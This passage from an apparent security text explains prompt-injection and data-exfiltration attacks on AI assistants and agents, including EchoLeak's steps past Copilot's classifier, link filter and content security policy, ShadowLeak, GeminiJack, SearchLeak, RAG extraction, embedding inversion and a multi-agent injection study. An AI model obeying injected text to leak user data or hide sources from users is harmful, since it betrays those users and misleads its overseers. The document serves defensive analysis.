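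The second safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, which should have prevented leaks through those links even if an injection succeeded. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window converts into formatted text. The most common way to write a Markdown link puts the address directly after the link's text. Another way gives the link a label and puts the address on a separate line. The filter removed only the common form, but the chat window displayed both. The filter also missed images written the second way. This made the attack much worse, because a browser loads images automatically, whereas a link leaks data only if someone clicks it.

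The third safeguard was a content security policy, a list of approved domains that a website sends along with a page. The browser loads images only from those domains, so it blocked the image from the attacker's domain, which was not on Copilot's list. This protection fails if an approved domain will pass a request on to an unapproved one. The list had more than two dozen entries, mostly Microsoft services, and Aim Labs searched them for one that would fetch an outside address on request. SharePoint would do so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but Microsoft Teams had no such condition. The researchers pointed the image at Teams and put the attacker's address inside the request. The browser allowed the request because Teams was an approved domain, and a Microsoft server then contacted the attacker's server.

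Copilot normally cites the emails it uses, and a citation might have alerted the employee. In the email, the attacker also asked the reader not to mention the message, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

Aim Labs studied each safeguard until it found a gap, and a gap in a fixed rule, such as a list of approved domains, works every time. If three independent safeguards each stopped nine attacks in ten, only one attack in a thousand would pass all three, but that calculation assumes attackers make a single blind attempt.

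### Disclosure and severity

*EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), gives the following timeline, based on public documents.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs builds the attack and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft begins partial repairs |
| May | Microsoft completes the fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim Labs publish the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 |

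The flaw therefore stayed open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers did not have to install a fix, but they also could not have repaired the flaw themselves.

The evidence that nobody used the flaw against customers comes mainly from Microsoft. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), marks the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" for exploitation on 14 June, according to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. None of these sources explains how Microsoft looked for earlier attacks. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the Teams function, so it was probably in the best position to check. A customer would have struggled to detect an attack because the browser's request went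 to a Microsoft domain that employees contact all day.

Aim Labs has published two different answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the company knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page, blames Copilot's default configuration and notes that organisations can label sensitive data or exclude external emails from Copilot. The answers may differ because the option to exclude external emails came later. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced ways to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

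Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines one number for how easy an attack is with another for how much damage it does. They agreed on ease, at 3.9, because the attacker needed no account and no action from the user. They differed on damage and on what CVSS calls scope, which is whether a flaw in one component gives access to resources under another component's protection. If the answer is yes, the formula weighs the damage more heavily and multiplies the total by 1.08:

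$$\text{NVD: } 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5 \qquad\quad \text{Microsoft: } 1.08 \times (4.7 + 3.9) \approx 9.3$$

The change of scope alone would have raised the score from 7.5 to 8.6. The other 0.7 comes from Microsoft's judgement that the attack could also slightly damage data integrity.

Microsoft's view of the scope fits the attack better than the NVD's. An outsider who could not open any company files obtained the contents of several because Copilot could read them. The NVD's view is still defensible, because Copilot already had permission to read everything that leaked.

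### Valid permissions at every step

The attack used no stolen or forged credentials. The mail system accepted an email from an unknown sender, as it is supposed to, and the employee had logged in properly. Copilot searched with the employee's permissions and opened only documents the employee could have opened. These permissions protected other people's files, but an employee's own data can also be sensitive, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out. Writing the answer required no permission, because access controls apply to reading a file, not to what a model writes afterwards.

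Copilot and Teams both acted as confused deputies in this chain. Copilot had permission to read the employee's documents and used it for the attacker. Teams was on the list of approved domains, and its fetching function let the attacker use that approval. Security engineers call this misuse of Teams server-side request forgery, an attack that existed long before language models.

Ravia compares Copilot to a setuid program, which on Unix systems runs with the rights of its owner rather than those of the person who starts it. Such a program lets ordinary users change their passwords even though they have no right to edit the password file. In this comparison, the email plays the role of the user with few rights, and Copilot is the program that uses greater rights on that user's behalf. The comparison is good up to a point, but Unix records who started a setuid program, so the program can check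 that users are changing only their own passwords. Copilot had no equivalent record of who wrote each sentence in its prompt.

Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argues that a precise name can lead to a precise defence. His example is the stack overflow, in which an attacker writes past the end of a program's memory buffer. Programmers learned to place a known value just beyond the buffer and stop the program if that value had changed. That defence works because a program can compare two values exactly, but no similarly exact test exists for whether a stranger's email caused a model to use a secret in its answer. Aim Labs says its commercial filter detects such violations, though Ravia publishes no detection rates.

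### Untrusted content, private data and a way out

On the day of publication, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He calls the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence, and can send data out. The attack needs all three. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but no private files has no private data to leak, and one that reads both still can't leak anything if it can't contact the outside world. Copilot combined all three in a single prompt and the answer it produced.

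The pattern also explains why nobody noticed the problem by inspecting the parts. Searching email and showing pictures in answers are reasonable features, and the Teams function presumably existed for a good reason too.

Reddy and Gujral, by contrast, write that prompt injection had been largely theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed real-world breaches. By that standard EchoLeak was theoretical too, since no attacker is known to have used it. Aim Labs's contribution was to demonstrate an attack on a widely used product that did not require the victim to click anything or point the assistant to a hostile document.

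### When the provider's own servers send the data

A week after EchoLeak became public, the security company Radware reported a related flaw to OpenAI. It affected Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail account and let it browse the web, which combines all three parts of Willison's pattern. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email disguised as a message about a company restructuring. The email contained instructions to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open a web page with those details in its URL. An attacker could hide these instructions with white or tiny text. When the user requested a report on the day's emails, the agent followed them.

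The agent was harder to fool than Copilot. It refused both a plain request to send personal data and an email claiming that the user wanted this. When it agreed to open the page, other restrictions sometimes blocked the request, and sometimes it opened the page but left out the data. The attack became reliable only once the email told the agent to encode the details first, supposedly for security, which made them look like a meaningless string to whatever checked the outgoing request. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran.

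The main difference from EchoLeak is where the request came from. Copilot's leak passed through the employee's browser, where a content security policy applied and a company could, in principle, log the traffic. Deep Research opened the page from OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the customer's firewall, web filter or monitoring software. The user saw nothing on the screen. Radware also found no limit on which addresses the agent could open, whereas OpenAI restricted the images that ChatGPT could display. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

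Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a similar flaw in Google's Gemini, reported in April 2025. The browsing tool could send a user's saved details and location to an outside site. Google's developers, like Copilot's, had secured what the assistant displayed but not what it fetched. Their protections against leaks through images and links did not cover the browsing tool.

EchoLeak's original route also kept appearing in other products. In June 2025, Noma Security found it in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and named it GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that an attacker could hide instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee ran a routine search, Gemini looked up sensitive terms across the company data it could access and put the results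 in an image address. This went further than EchoLeak as Ravia describes it, because the hidden instructions made Gemini run a new search rather than only take what was already in the prompt.

A year after EchoLeak, Copilot had another such flaw, which the data security company Varonis (2026) named SearchLeak. It required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft domain. The link contained the attacker's instructions, so Copilot did not have to retrieve them from an email. Copilot's search then collected emails, files or login codes. According to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the chain ended with a server-side request forgery through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing was among the approved image domains that Aim Labs had listed in 2025. After Microsoft fixed the reported route through Teams, Bing provided an equivalent one.

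| Flaw | Where the instructions were | What sent the data out | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Browser loading an image, through Teams | Asked Copilot a question |
| ShadowLeak | Email | OpenAI's servers opening a web page | Requested a report on emails |
| GeminiJack | Document, calendar invitation or email | Browser loading an image | Ran a routine search |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft domain | A request through Bing | Clicked the link |

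Severity scores are a poor guide to how these flaws compare. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak a score of 6.5 and the NVD gave it 7.5, although Microsoft still labelled the flaw critical.

### What the fixes cost

Willison's pattern suggests three kinds of fix, since removing any one of its three parts stops the leak. Nobody would want an assistant without access to private data, so the practical options are to keep untrusted content away from that data or to block the routes by which data can leave.

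Reddy and Gujral propose keeping internal and external material in separate tiers and answering each question from one tier only. External emails would enter the prompt only when the user asks for them. This would have stopped EchoLeak at the start. But the assistant could no longer tell the employee in purchasing how a supplier's latest offer compares with the current contract, because the answer needs both an external email and an internal file. Companies buy such assistants to answer questions like this. The separation also has gaps, because a colleague may forward the hostile email, which then looks internal, and SearchLeak's instructions didn't arrive by email.

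A weaker version leaves external text in the prompt but marks it as untrusted. This barely reduces usefulness, but the experiments by Ye and colleagues give little reason to rely on such labels.

Restricting the output is less disruptive. Microsoft could remove every outside link and image from Copilot's answers, and users would lose some clickable sources and pictures. But it is hard to catch them all. EchoLeak got through because the filter and the chat window interpreted Markdown differently, so it is safer to have the chat window itself block outside links and images, however the model has written them. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft now strips certain links and images from incoming external content. That would remove ready-made ones in an attacker's email, but not an address that the model puts together itself. Scanning answers for secrets can similarly miss data that has been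 encoded, as ShadowLeak showed.

The most dependable control is to let the software contact only a list of approved addresses, because this works no matter what the model has read or written. In a chat window, users lose only a few previews and images. But the list has to contain specific addresses that are known not to forward requests, because approving a whole domain, such as Teams or Bing, approves every function it offers. Someone also has to review the list whenever one of those services adds a function.

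Defenses also have to block every route by which data can leave. Matsuoka uses the term "cut set" for a group of controls that together block every path to the harm. Aim Labs had found three ways to get data out of Copilot: a link that the employee clicks, an image through SharePoint and an image through Teams. Blocking only Teams would have left the other two, which needed some action by the employee but would still have worked.

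Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against each step of the attack in a table, which they call theoretical because they ran no experiments. They expect address lists, strict content security policies, a tightly controlled image service and human approval to prevent a leak that needs no clicks. They expect separation by source not to prevent one. This contradicts their statement that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The table is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of which defence works best.

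An agent like Deep Research cannot be restricted to a fixed list of addresses, because its purpose is to open pages that nobody listed in advance. Its developers could instead allow it to open only addresses that appeared in search results or in the user's request. This rule would block an address that the agent had assembled from someone's personal details. However, the agent could no longer fill in search forms or look up a record by name on many sites, and a patient attacker might still extract a little information through the agent's choice of which permitted pages to open.

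Alternatively, the agent could ask the user before contacting an unfamiliar site. That might work for an assistant that asks twice a day, but a research agent may open dozens of pages for one report, and few people would read the thirtieth request carefully. Radware recommends software that compares the agent's actions with the user's original goal and blocks those that don't fit. This software would have to run where the agent runs or receive its full activity log, and customers of a service like Deep Research depend on the provider for either.

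## Extracting a private knowledge base by asking questions

EchoLeak required an email planted in the victim's mailbox, but someone who can already query a RAG system may be able to copy much of its store without planting anything. A customer might copy a paid medical library to start a rival service, or an employee might try to read a colleague's personnel file. The customer is entitled to each answer but not to the whole collection, so the defense is mostly to detect and slow down bulk copying. The employee should never receive any of the file, and preventing that depends on permissions.

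### Making the model repeat what it retrieved

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built each extraction query from some text for the search to match and an instruction for the model to repeat whatever the search found. They tested this on 500,000 Enron emails, retrieving two emails per query. When the text to match was random web text, 250 queries retrieved 452 different emails, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced at least 20 tokens of stored text in 116 of its answers. When the text targeted contact details instead, 250 queries extracted 205 pieces of personal information.

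The 452 emails are less than 0.1% of the store, but the experiment could not have reached much more. If a store holds *N* passages and each of *B* queries retrieves *k* of them, then

$$\text{share of the store retrieved} \le \frac{kB}{N}$$

which here is 2 × 250 / 500,000, or 0.1%. Percentages from extraction experiments therefore mean little without the size of the store.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, attacked 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which their makers can add files. The GPTs covered fields such as law and medicine, and all 25 leaked text from their files within two queries. In a longer test, 100 queries recovered 41.7% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter novel but only 3.2% of a 1.57-million-word collection of Wikipedia articles. The collection still yielded more words, about 50,000 compared with 32,000 from the novel, probably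 because the questions about the novel overlapped more.

Such attacks still work on newer models. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks, with 200 queries each, on systems built with models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The 2024 attack by Zeng and colleagues made GPT-5.1 reproduce more than half of a retrieved passage in 84.5% to 100% of queries, depending on the dataset. Ye and colleagues found that planted commands mostly fail against models from 2025, but here the command comes from the user, whom developers train the model to obey. Across the models tested, those that scored higher on a test of instruction-following tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58).

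Zhang and colleagues found that the product of two rates predicts total leakage fairly well: how often the model repeats retrieved text, and how many different passages the queries reach as a share of the possible maximum. One attack, *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), chooses new queries from keywords in earlier answers. On Enron emails with Gemini 3 Flash, the model repeated text every time and the queries reached 88.4% of the maximum, so the predicted leakage was 88.4%, and the measured leakage was 88.3%. With DeepSeek-V3, which repeated text in only 12% of queries, leakage fell to 6.8%. The leakage figures are shares of the most that 200 queries could retrieve, not of the whole store. At five passages per query, that maximum is 1,000 passages, so 88.3% would be 883 passages whether the store held a thousand or a million.

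Telling the model not to repeat its context barely helps. When Qi, Zhang and colleagues tried it with Llama 3 8B, the share of text recovered fell from 88.9% to 87.6%. A separate model that screens each query works much better against crude attacks. In a test on financial texts with DeepSeek-V3, such a screen reduced leakage to below 1% for five of the six attacks. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the copying instruction as part of a reasoning task, leakage rose to as much as 59.6% despite the screen. Adding a filter that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text lowered that figure to 26.5%.

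### Questions that look harmless

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, dispense with the copying instruction. Their attack, IKEA, only needs to start from the store's general subject, such as medicine. A language model lists related concepts and writes an ordinary question about one of them. If the system declines to answer, the attack avoids similar concepts in future. If it answers, the attack picks a new concept *w* using the last question *q* and its answer *y*:

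$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w}\, s(w, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(w, y) \ge \gamma\, s(q, y)$$

Here *s* is cosine similarity, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far the new concept may stray. The new concept is as different as possible from the old question while staying reasonably close to the answer. The questions therefore gradually move into parts of the store that earlier ones missed, and the attacker keeps the answers.

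Wang and colleagues report that the IKEA attack extracts more than 91% of text passages. When Zhang and colleagues retested it, it extracted between 1% and 31% of the possible maximum. Different counting methods probably explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues counted a passage only if the answer reproduced much of its wording, while an ordinary question usually gets a paraphrase. A paraphrase could reveal a company's repair instructions as well as an exact copy would, though it would infringe less on a novelist's work.

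The attack in *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses ordinary questions but plans them better. It maps the facts collected so far and uses gaps in the map to choose the next question. If the map contains fixes for two software faults but not for a third, the next question is about the third. The researchers tested the attack on samples of 1,000 documents from four collections, allowing 1,000 questions and retrieving ten documents for each. On average, it retrieved 66.8% of the documents, against 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAGThief, an older attack that asks for copied text. When the system ran on GPT-4o mini, RAGThief got nothing, while the new attack still reached between 46.5% and 79.9%.

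A thousand questions at ten documents each could retrieve at most 10,000 documents, which is ten times the size of these small stores but only 10% of a store of 100,000. The figures also count documents that entered the prompt, though much of their text may never appear in the answer. The choice of measure affects which attack looks best. *SNAPRAG* (2026) states that RAGThief beats IKEA in most scenarios when the measure is correctly extracted documents.

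The usefulness of the stolen answers is a better indication of the damage. Yao and colleagues used the answers they extracted to build a substitute system, which could answer only 38% to 53% of test questions. In their tests with Llama 3 8B, retrieving 70% of a 1,000-document store took between 568 and 4,040 questions. At $20 per 1,000 requests, the price they quote for Google's Vertex AI Search, this would cost only about $11 to $81.

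Screening queries doesn't help much against IKEA, because its questions contain nothing suspicious. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested four defences against six attacks, and the query screen failed only against IKEA. They also set a minimum similarity score for retrieved passages. A minimum of 0.3 hampered attacks that used random or artificial text, but IKEA's questions typically scored around 0.4. A minimum of 0.5 stopped nearly everything, but it also made the search miss many more of the passages honest users needed.

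Summarising the retrieved text before the model answers has a similar weakness. Zeng and colleagues found that it halved leakage from random queries but in some tests increased the number of personal details that leaked, because a good summary keeps the details relevant to the query. An operator could instead limit questions per account and count how many different passages each account has drawn on. A customer with a medical problem needs a few dozen passages, so an account that had drawn on half the library would stand out. Attackers could get around these limits by spreading their questions over several accounts, but that would take more work.

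### Learning whether a document is in the store

Membership inference tests whether a store contains a particular document, which can itself be sensitive information. If a store contains only the records of patients in an addiction programme, confirming that it holds someone's record reveals that the person was treated for addiction. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) describes a direct method in which the attacker submits a text and asks whether it appears in the model's context. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses natural questions on the document's topic and reports that existing defences rarely detect them. The attacker must already have the document or know a good deal about its contents.

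### Whose permissions the search uses

Many leaks inside companies happen without an attack. To build a complete index, a company usually has the indexing program read documents through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If searches also run with that account's rights, they cover every employee's files, no matter who asks. Someone who innocently asks how bonuses work may then receive a passage about a colleague's bonus. As *Securing the Agent* (2026) explains, retrieval systems rank documents by relevance, not authorization, so a confidential passage can come up simply because it scores highest.

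The retrieval system is a confused deputy here. In the supplier example, the retrieval agent's OAuth token doesn't identify the employee who asked, so the agent cannot apply that employee's permissions unless the orchestrator passes the employee's identity along with the task.

### Where to check permissions

Suppose a store holds 1,000 passages, an employee called Maya is allowed to see 200 of them, and each search returns the ten most relevant. Assume that relevance is unrelated to permission. If the system doesn't check permissions, about eight of the ten passages added to her prompt will be ones she isn't allowed to see.

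If the system filters before the search, it ranks only Maya's 200 passages and returns the best ten, so no forbidden text reaches the prompt. But the search then needs permission labels for every passage, and *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) notes that this information must stay available during retrieval. Some shortcuts that speed up searches of large stores can also miss good matches when a filter excludes most passages. A company could instead keep a separate index for each group, which works well for separate clients but badly for employees with overlapping access rights.

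If the system filters after the search, it finds the best ten of all 1,000 passages and removes those Maya may not see. About two remain on average. The chance that none remain is

$$\frac{\binom{800}{10}}{\binom{1000}{10}} \approx 0.11$$

so about one question in nine gets no passages at all, even though 200 were available to her. Retrieving 50 would leave ten on average, but on a sensitive subject nearly all of the best 50 could be forbidden. Missing results can also reveal something. If Maya's questions about a factory normally get full answers, and a question about its closure gets none, she may guess that restricted documents on the closure exist. Forbidden text may also leak through logs or a second ranking model that handle the passages before the filter does.

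The weakest option is to give the model all ten passages and tell it what Maya may see. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to enforce access rules for invented job roles and reports 85% accuracy. If a model misjudged 15% of forbidden passages, independently of one another, the chance of exposing at least one of eight would be

$$1 - 0.85^{8} \approx 0.73$$

The assumption is crude because accuracy also counts wrongful refusals, and errors on similar passages tend to occur together. But even with a far better model, the eight passages would still be in the prompt, and Maya could keep rewording her question to try to extract one. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), about agents that query company databases, likewise recommends making these checks outside the language model and before the query runs.

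| Method | Forbidden passages in Maya's prompt | What she may lose | What may leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | None | Some matches, if the search takes shortcuts | Passages with wrong labels |
| Filter after the search | None | Most results, and sometimes all | Hints that restricted documents exist, and text in logs |
| Tell the model to withhold | About eight | Passages the model wrongly withholds | Any of the eight |

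### Permissions that have gone out of date

Filtering before the search still depends on labels, which are usually copies of the file system's permissions. Suppose the indexing program runs every night, and one morning a manager removes Maya from a project folder. The file system immediately blocks her from opening the folder, but the labels in the index still list her as a reader, so the filter lets the project's passages into her prompts until the next run. If the program updates only documents whose text has changed, the old labels could remain for months, because removing a reader doesn't change the text. Deleted documents can similarly remain in the index.

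A company can reduce this problem by checking permissions for the ten selected passages in the source system just before they enter the prompt. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes new defences that verify permissions again at this point. Ten lookups are manageable, unlike 1,000, but they slow each answer, and the system has to withhold passages if the source doesn't respond. The second check can only remove passages, so if Maya gains access to a folder, she still has to wait for the index to update.

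Neither check covers text that has already left the index. Last week's summary of the project's files may still be in Maya's chat history or in an agent's memory. *AGL-1* (2026) recommends recording, for every retrieval, the user's identity, the permission decision and the version of each source. These records would not remove old summaries, but they would let the company see who had received the text.

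### When permitted passages add up to a secret

Even perfect permissions leave another gap, because several passages that Maya may read can together reveal something she may not know. Suppose one report gives the average salary of a five-person team as £60,000. After one member leaves, the next report gives the average for the remaining four as £58,000. If nobody else's pay changed, the person who left earned

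$$5 \times 60{,}000 - 4 \times 58{,}000 = £68{,}000$$

An attacker can also combine facts without arithmetic. For example, a director's travel dates, a lawyer's room booking and a supplier's question about transferring its contract might together suggest a secret merger.

A determined employee could always piece together private information by hand. Retrieval makes this much easier, because a single question can gather related passages from many folders, and the model may draw a conclusion from them without being asked. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* therefore argues that checking a user's identity before retrieval is not enough.

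Aggregation is hard to prevent. A company could hide all passages that mention a sensitive project or person, but employees would lose access to a lot of harmless material, and the room booking could still be visible because it might mention neither. The company could check each answer against a list of secrets, but the list would itself be sensitive, and someone would have to think of every secret in advance. Refusing to give averages for small groups is a long-established and fairly effective way to protect numerical data, but it wouldn't stop someone from inferring the merger.

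### What stored vectors reveal

An attacker can also target the database that holds a store's embeddings. Embedding doesn't encrypt text, so an attacker can often recover the text from its vector, which researchers call embedding inversion. Because the vectors look like meaningless lists of numbers, a company might treat them as less sensitive than the documents.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced vec2text, which reconstructs text from a stolen embedding vector, *e*. One model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model that produced *e*, which gives a vector *ê*. A second model uses the difference, *e* − *ê*, to correct the guess, and the process repeats. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best reported result.

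That result depends on favourable conditions. Thirty-two tokens are about two dozen words, whereas a passage in a RAG store may run to several paragraphs. The attacker has to know which embedding model produced the vectors and have access to it, and vec2text needs a separately trained inverter for each model. Access is cheap, however. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding five million 70-token documents cost $35. Adding random noise to the vectors makes vec2text less effective.

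*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) removes some of these obstacles. Its method works on different embedding models without a new inverter for each, and it tolerates modest noise. On Enron emails, it recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every embedding model tested. That doesn't mean it recovered 80% of the emails word for word, but names and figures may be all a thief wants.

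Some proposed systems build permissions into the vectors, for example by rotating each group's vectors differently so that one group's queries no longer match another group's passages. Rotation preserves the angles between a group's own vectors, so searches within the group still work, but someone who steals the rotated vectors can also still work out which of the group's passages resemble one another.

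Many RAG databases store each passage's text beside its vector, so a thief can read the text without inverting the vector. Inversion matters most when a company keeps the text on its own servers and sends only the vectors to an outside search provider. In both cases, the vector database needs the same access limits, encryption and backup rules as the source documents. If the permission filter runs in the chat application, anyone with a direct login to the database bypasses it. When a company deletes a confidential document, it also has to delete the document's vectors, including those in backups.

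## A six-agent pipeline attacked at fourteen points

Permission filters control whose questions can retrieve a passage, but they don't stop a hostile passage from steering the agents that read it. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how often this happens in a longer chain. They built a six-agent system that analyses companies' filings with the SEC, the US financial regulator, and attacked the system along 14 routes.

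An orchestrator divides the work. A retrieval agent fetches filings, a code agent runs calculations, an analysis agent works with database records, a compliance agent checks the results against regulations, and an output agent delivers them. The attacker controls some of the content the agents read but does not control any of the agents. For each route, Paul and Nandy prepared 50 payloads (pieces of hostile text) and counted an attempt as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted role. The agents already had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

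| Where the attack enters | Success rate of each route | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Overriding instructions 22%, imitating system text 18%, redefining the task 16% | 19% |
| Tool output | Poisoned document 48%, poisoned response from an outside service 44%, poisoned tool description 42%, altered output format 38% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned response 36%, imitated system formatting 34%, overlong response 28%, unauthorised delegation 26% | 31% |
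| Orchestrator's coordination | Wrong routing 32%, corrupted aggregation 28%, workflow kept running 24% | 28% |

Tool output was the most vulnerable point, probably because it is normally long and varied. Attacks between agents start from an agent that is already compromised. In a poisoned response, that agent's output contains instructions for the agent that receives it. An overlong response pushes the receiver's own instructions out of its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. A company that screens only outside input would miss both attacks because these messages stay inside the system.

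### Three steps in a row

Suppose an attacker wants a planted document to corrupt the final report. The retrieval agent has to follow the document (48%), its response has to steer another agent (36%), and that agent's output has to corrupt the way the orchestrator combines the results (28%). If the three steps are independent, the chance per attempt is

$$0.48 \times 0.36 \times 0.28 \approx 0.0484$$

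or about 4.8%. That sounds low, but an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0484)^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. If all the agents run on the same model, text that works on one is more likely to work on the next. In the extreme case, the full attack would succeed 28% of the time, the rate of its hardest step. But Paul and Nandy tested each route separately, with payloads written for that route. A single document would have to work on the retrieval agent, survive that agent's rewording and then work on two more agents. If few documents can do this, the true rate could be close to zero. However, attacks worked better on the team of agents that Chang and colleagues tested than on a single agent, so multiplying the rates of separate steps can also greatly underestimate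 the risk.

Repeated attempts aren't independent either, since they all target the same models and instructions. If one pipeline in ten let through 48% of attempts and the other nine let through none, the average would still be 4.8%, but 50 attempts on each would break into only one pipeline in ten. Getting 50 hostile documents into the store may also be hard, because companies file with the SEC under their own names.

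### Problems with the success rates

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. Paul and Nandy tried each route on all three models and reported its highest rate, so the 48%, 36% and 28% may come from three different models, and perhaps no single model is that weak at all three steps. Taking the highest rate also inflates the figures through chance. If every model had a true rate of 40%, the highest of three samples of 50 would average about 46%.

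When payloads failed in early rounds, the researchers rewrote them until the payloads did better against the agents' instructions. A persistent attacker would do the same, but the rates partly depend on how long the researchers kept revising.

The abstract also reports that four of the six agents (67%) were vulnerable. I am wary of this figure because the results name only four agents as specific targets: the orchestrator and the retrieval, code and analysis agents. The compliance and output agents may just have faced fewer attacks. A smaller discrepancy is that the orchestrator is a target in eight routes according to the text but nine according to the table.

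### Four defences, alone and combined

Paul and Nandy then added four defences that don't depend on the agents' instructions:

- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature to each message between agents, along with a provenance record. Agents quarantine unsigned messages.
- Boundary filters check every message entering or leaving an agent for its format, its length and any text that looks like an instruction.
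- Tool limits give each agent access only to the tools its role needs. The retrieval agent, for example, cannot run code.
- Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern and flags unusual recipients, volumes or sequences.

| Defence | User's request | Tool output | Between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
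| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence works everywhere, so combining them is sensible. Tool limits stopped every observed attempt to gain extra privileges but did not stop most of the attacks in the table. An agent can do harm with the tools it is supposed to have, for instance by approving a filing it should have rejected.

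The extra delay is small. Signing adds 3 milliseconds per message and filtering adds 12, so a job with 15 messages takes 225 milliseconds longer, on top of 4.8 seconds. False alarms are more of a nuisance. The filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages, and if these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a job with 15 messages is

$$1 - 0.977^{15} \approx 0.29$$

So nearly three harmless jobs in ten would have a message held up.

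The headline result is that the four defences together reduce attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. But weighting the last row of the table by the number of routes in each category gives

$$\frac{3(3.8) + 4(4.6) + 4(1.2) + 3(3.4)}{14} = 3.2\%$$

The error makes the defences look worse than the table does, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to oversell them. Other numbers are also inconsistent. Four routes with 50 attempts each make 200 attempts, so the rates for tool output and messages between agents should be multiples of 0.5%, but 4.6%, 2.8% and 1.2% are not. Perhaps the defence tests used a different number of attempts. Until someone repeats the experiment, the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

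The payloads were also tuned against the agents' instructions, not the new defences. An attacker who knew about the filter would write text to get past it, as Aim Labs did with Copilot's classifier. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

### What a signature proves

Attacks between agents fell 91% after signing was introduced, which is the largest improvement in the table and the hardest to explain. To sign a message, the sender's software computes a number from the text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

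Suppose the retrieval agent reads a poisoned filing and writes a response that contains the attacker's instructions. Its software signs the response as usual, and the signature is valid because the agent did send exactly those words. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions cannot forge signatures, but this attack doesn't require forgery.

The 2.8% figure doesn't follow from the researchers' account either. They credit signing with stopping three of the four routes between agents, but not the overlong response. If that route stayed at 28% and the others fell to zero, the average would be 7%. The boundary filters, which check every message for length and for instructions, had no effect on attacks between agents. Given how the two defenses work, one would expect roughly the opposite. One possible explanation is that the researchers inserted hostile messages into the channel themselves,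 without the sending agent's key. Signing would stop those messages, but not the ones an agent signs itself after reading a poisoned filing.

The provenance record could do more than the signature. If it showed that a filing had contributed to a response, the receiving agent's software could block that response from triggering certain actions. The software would need a rule for which actions to block, and checking the signature doesn't provide one.

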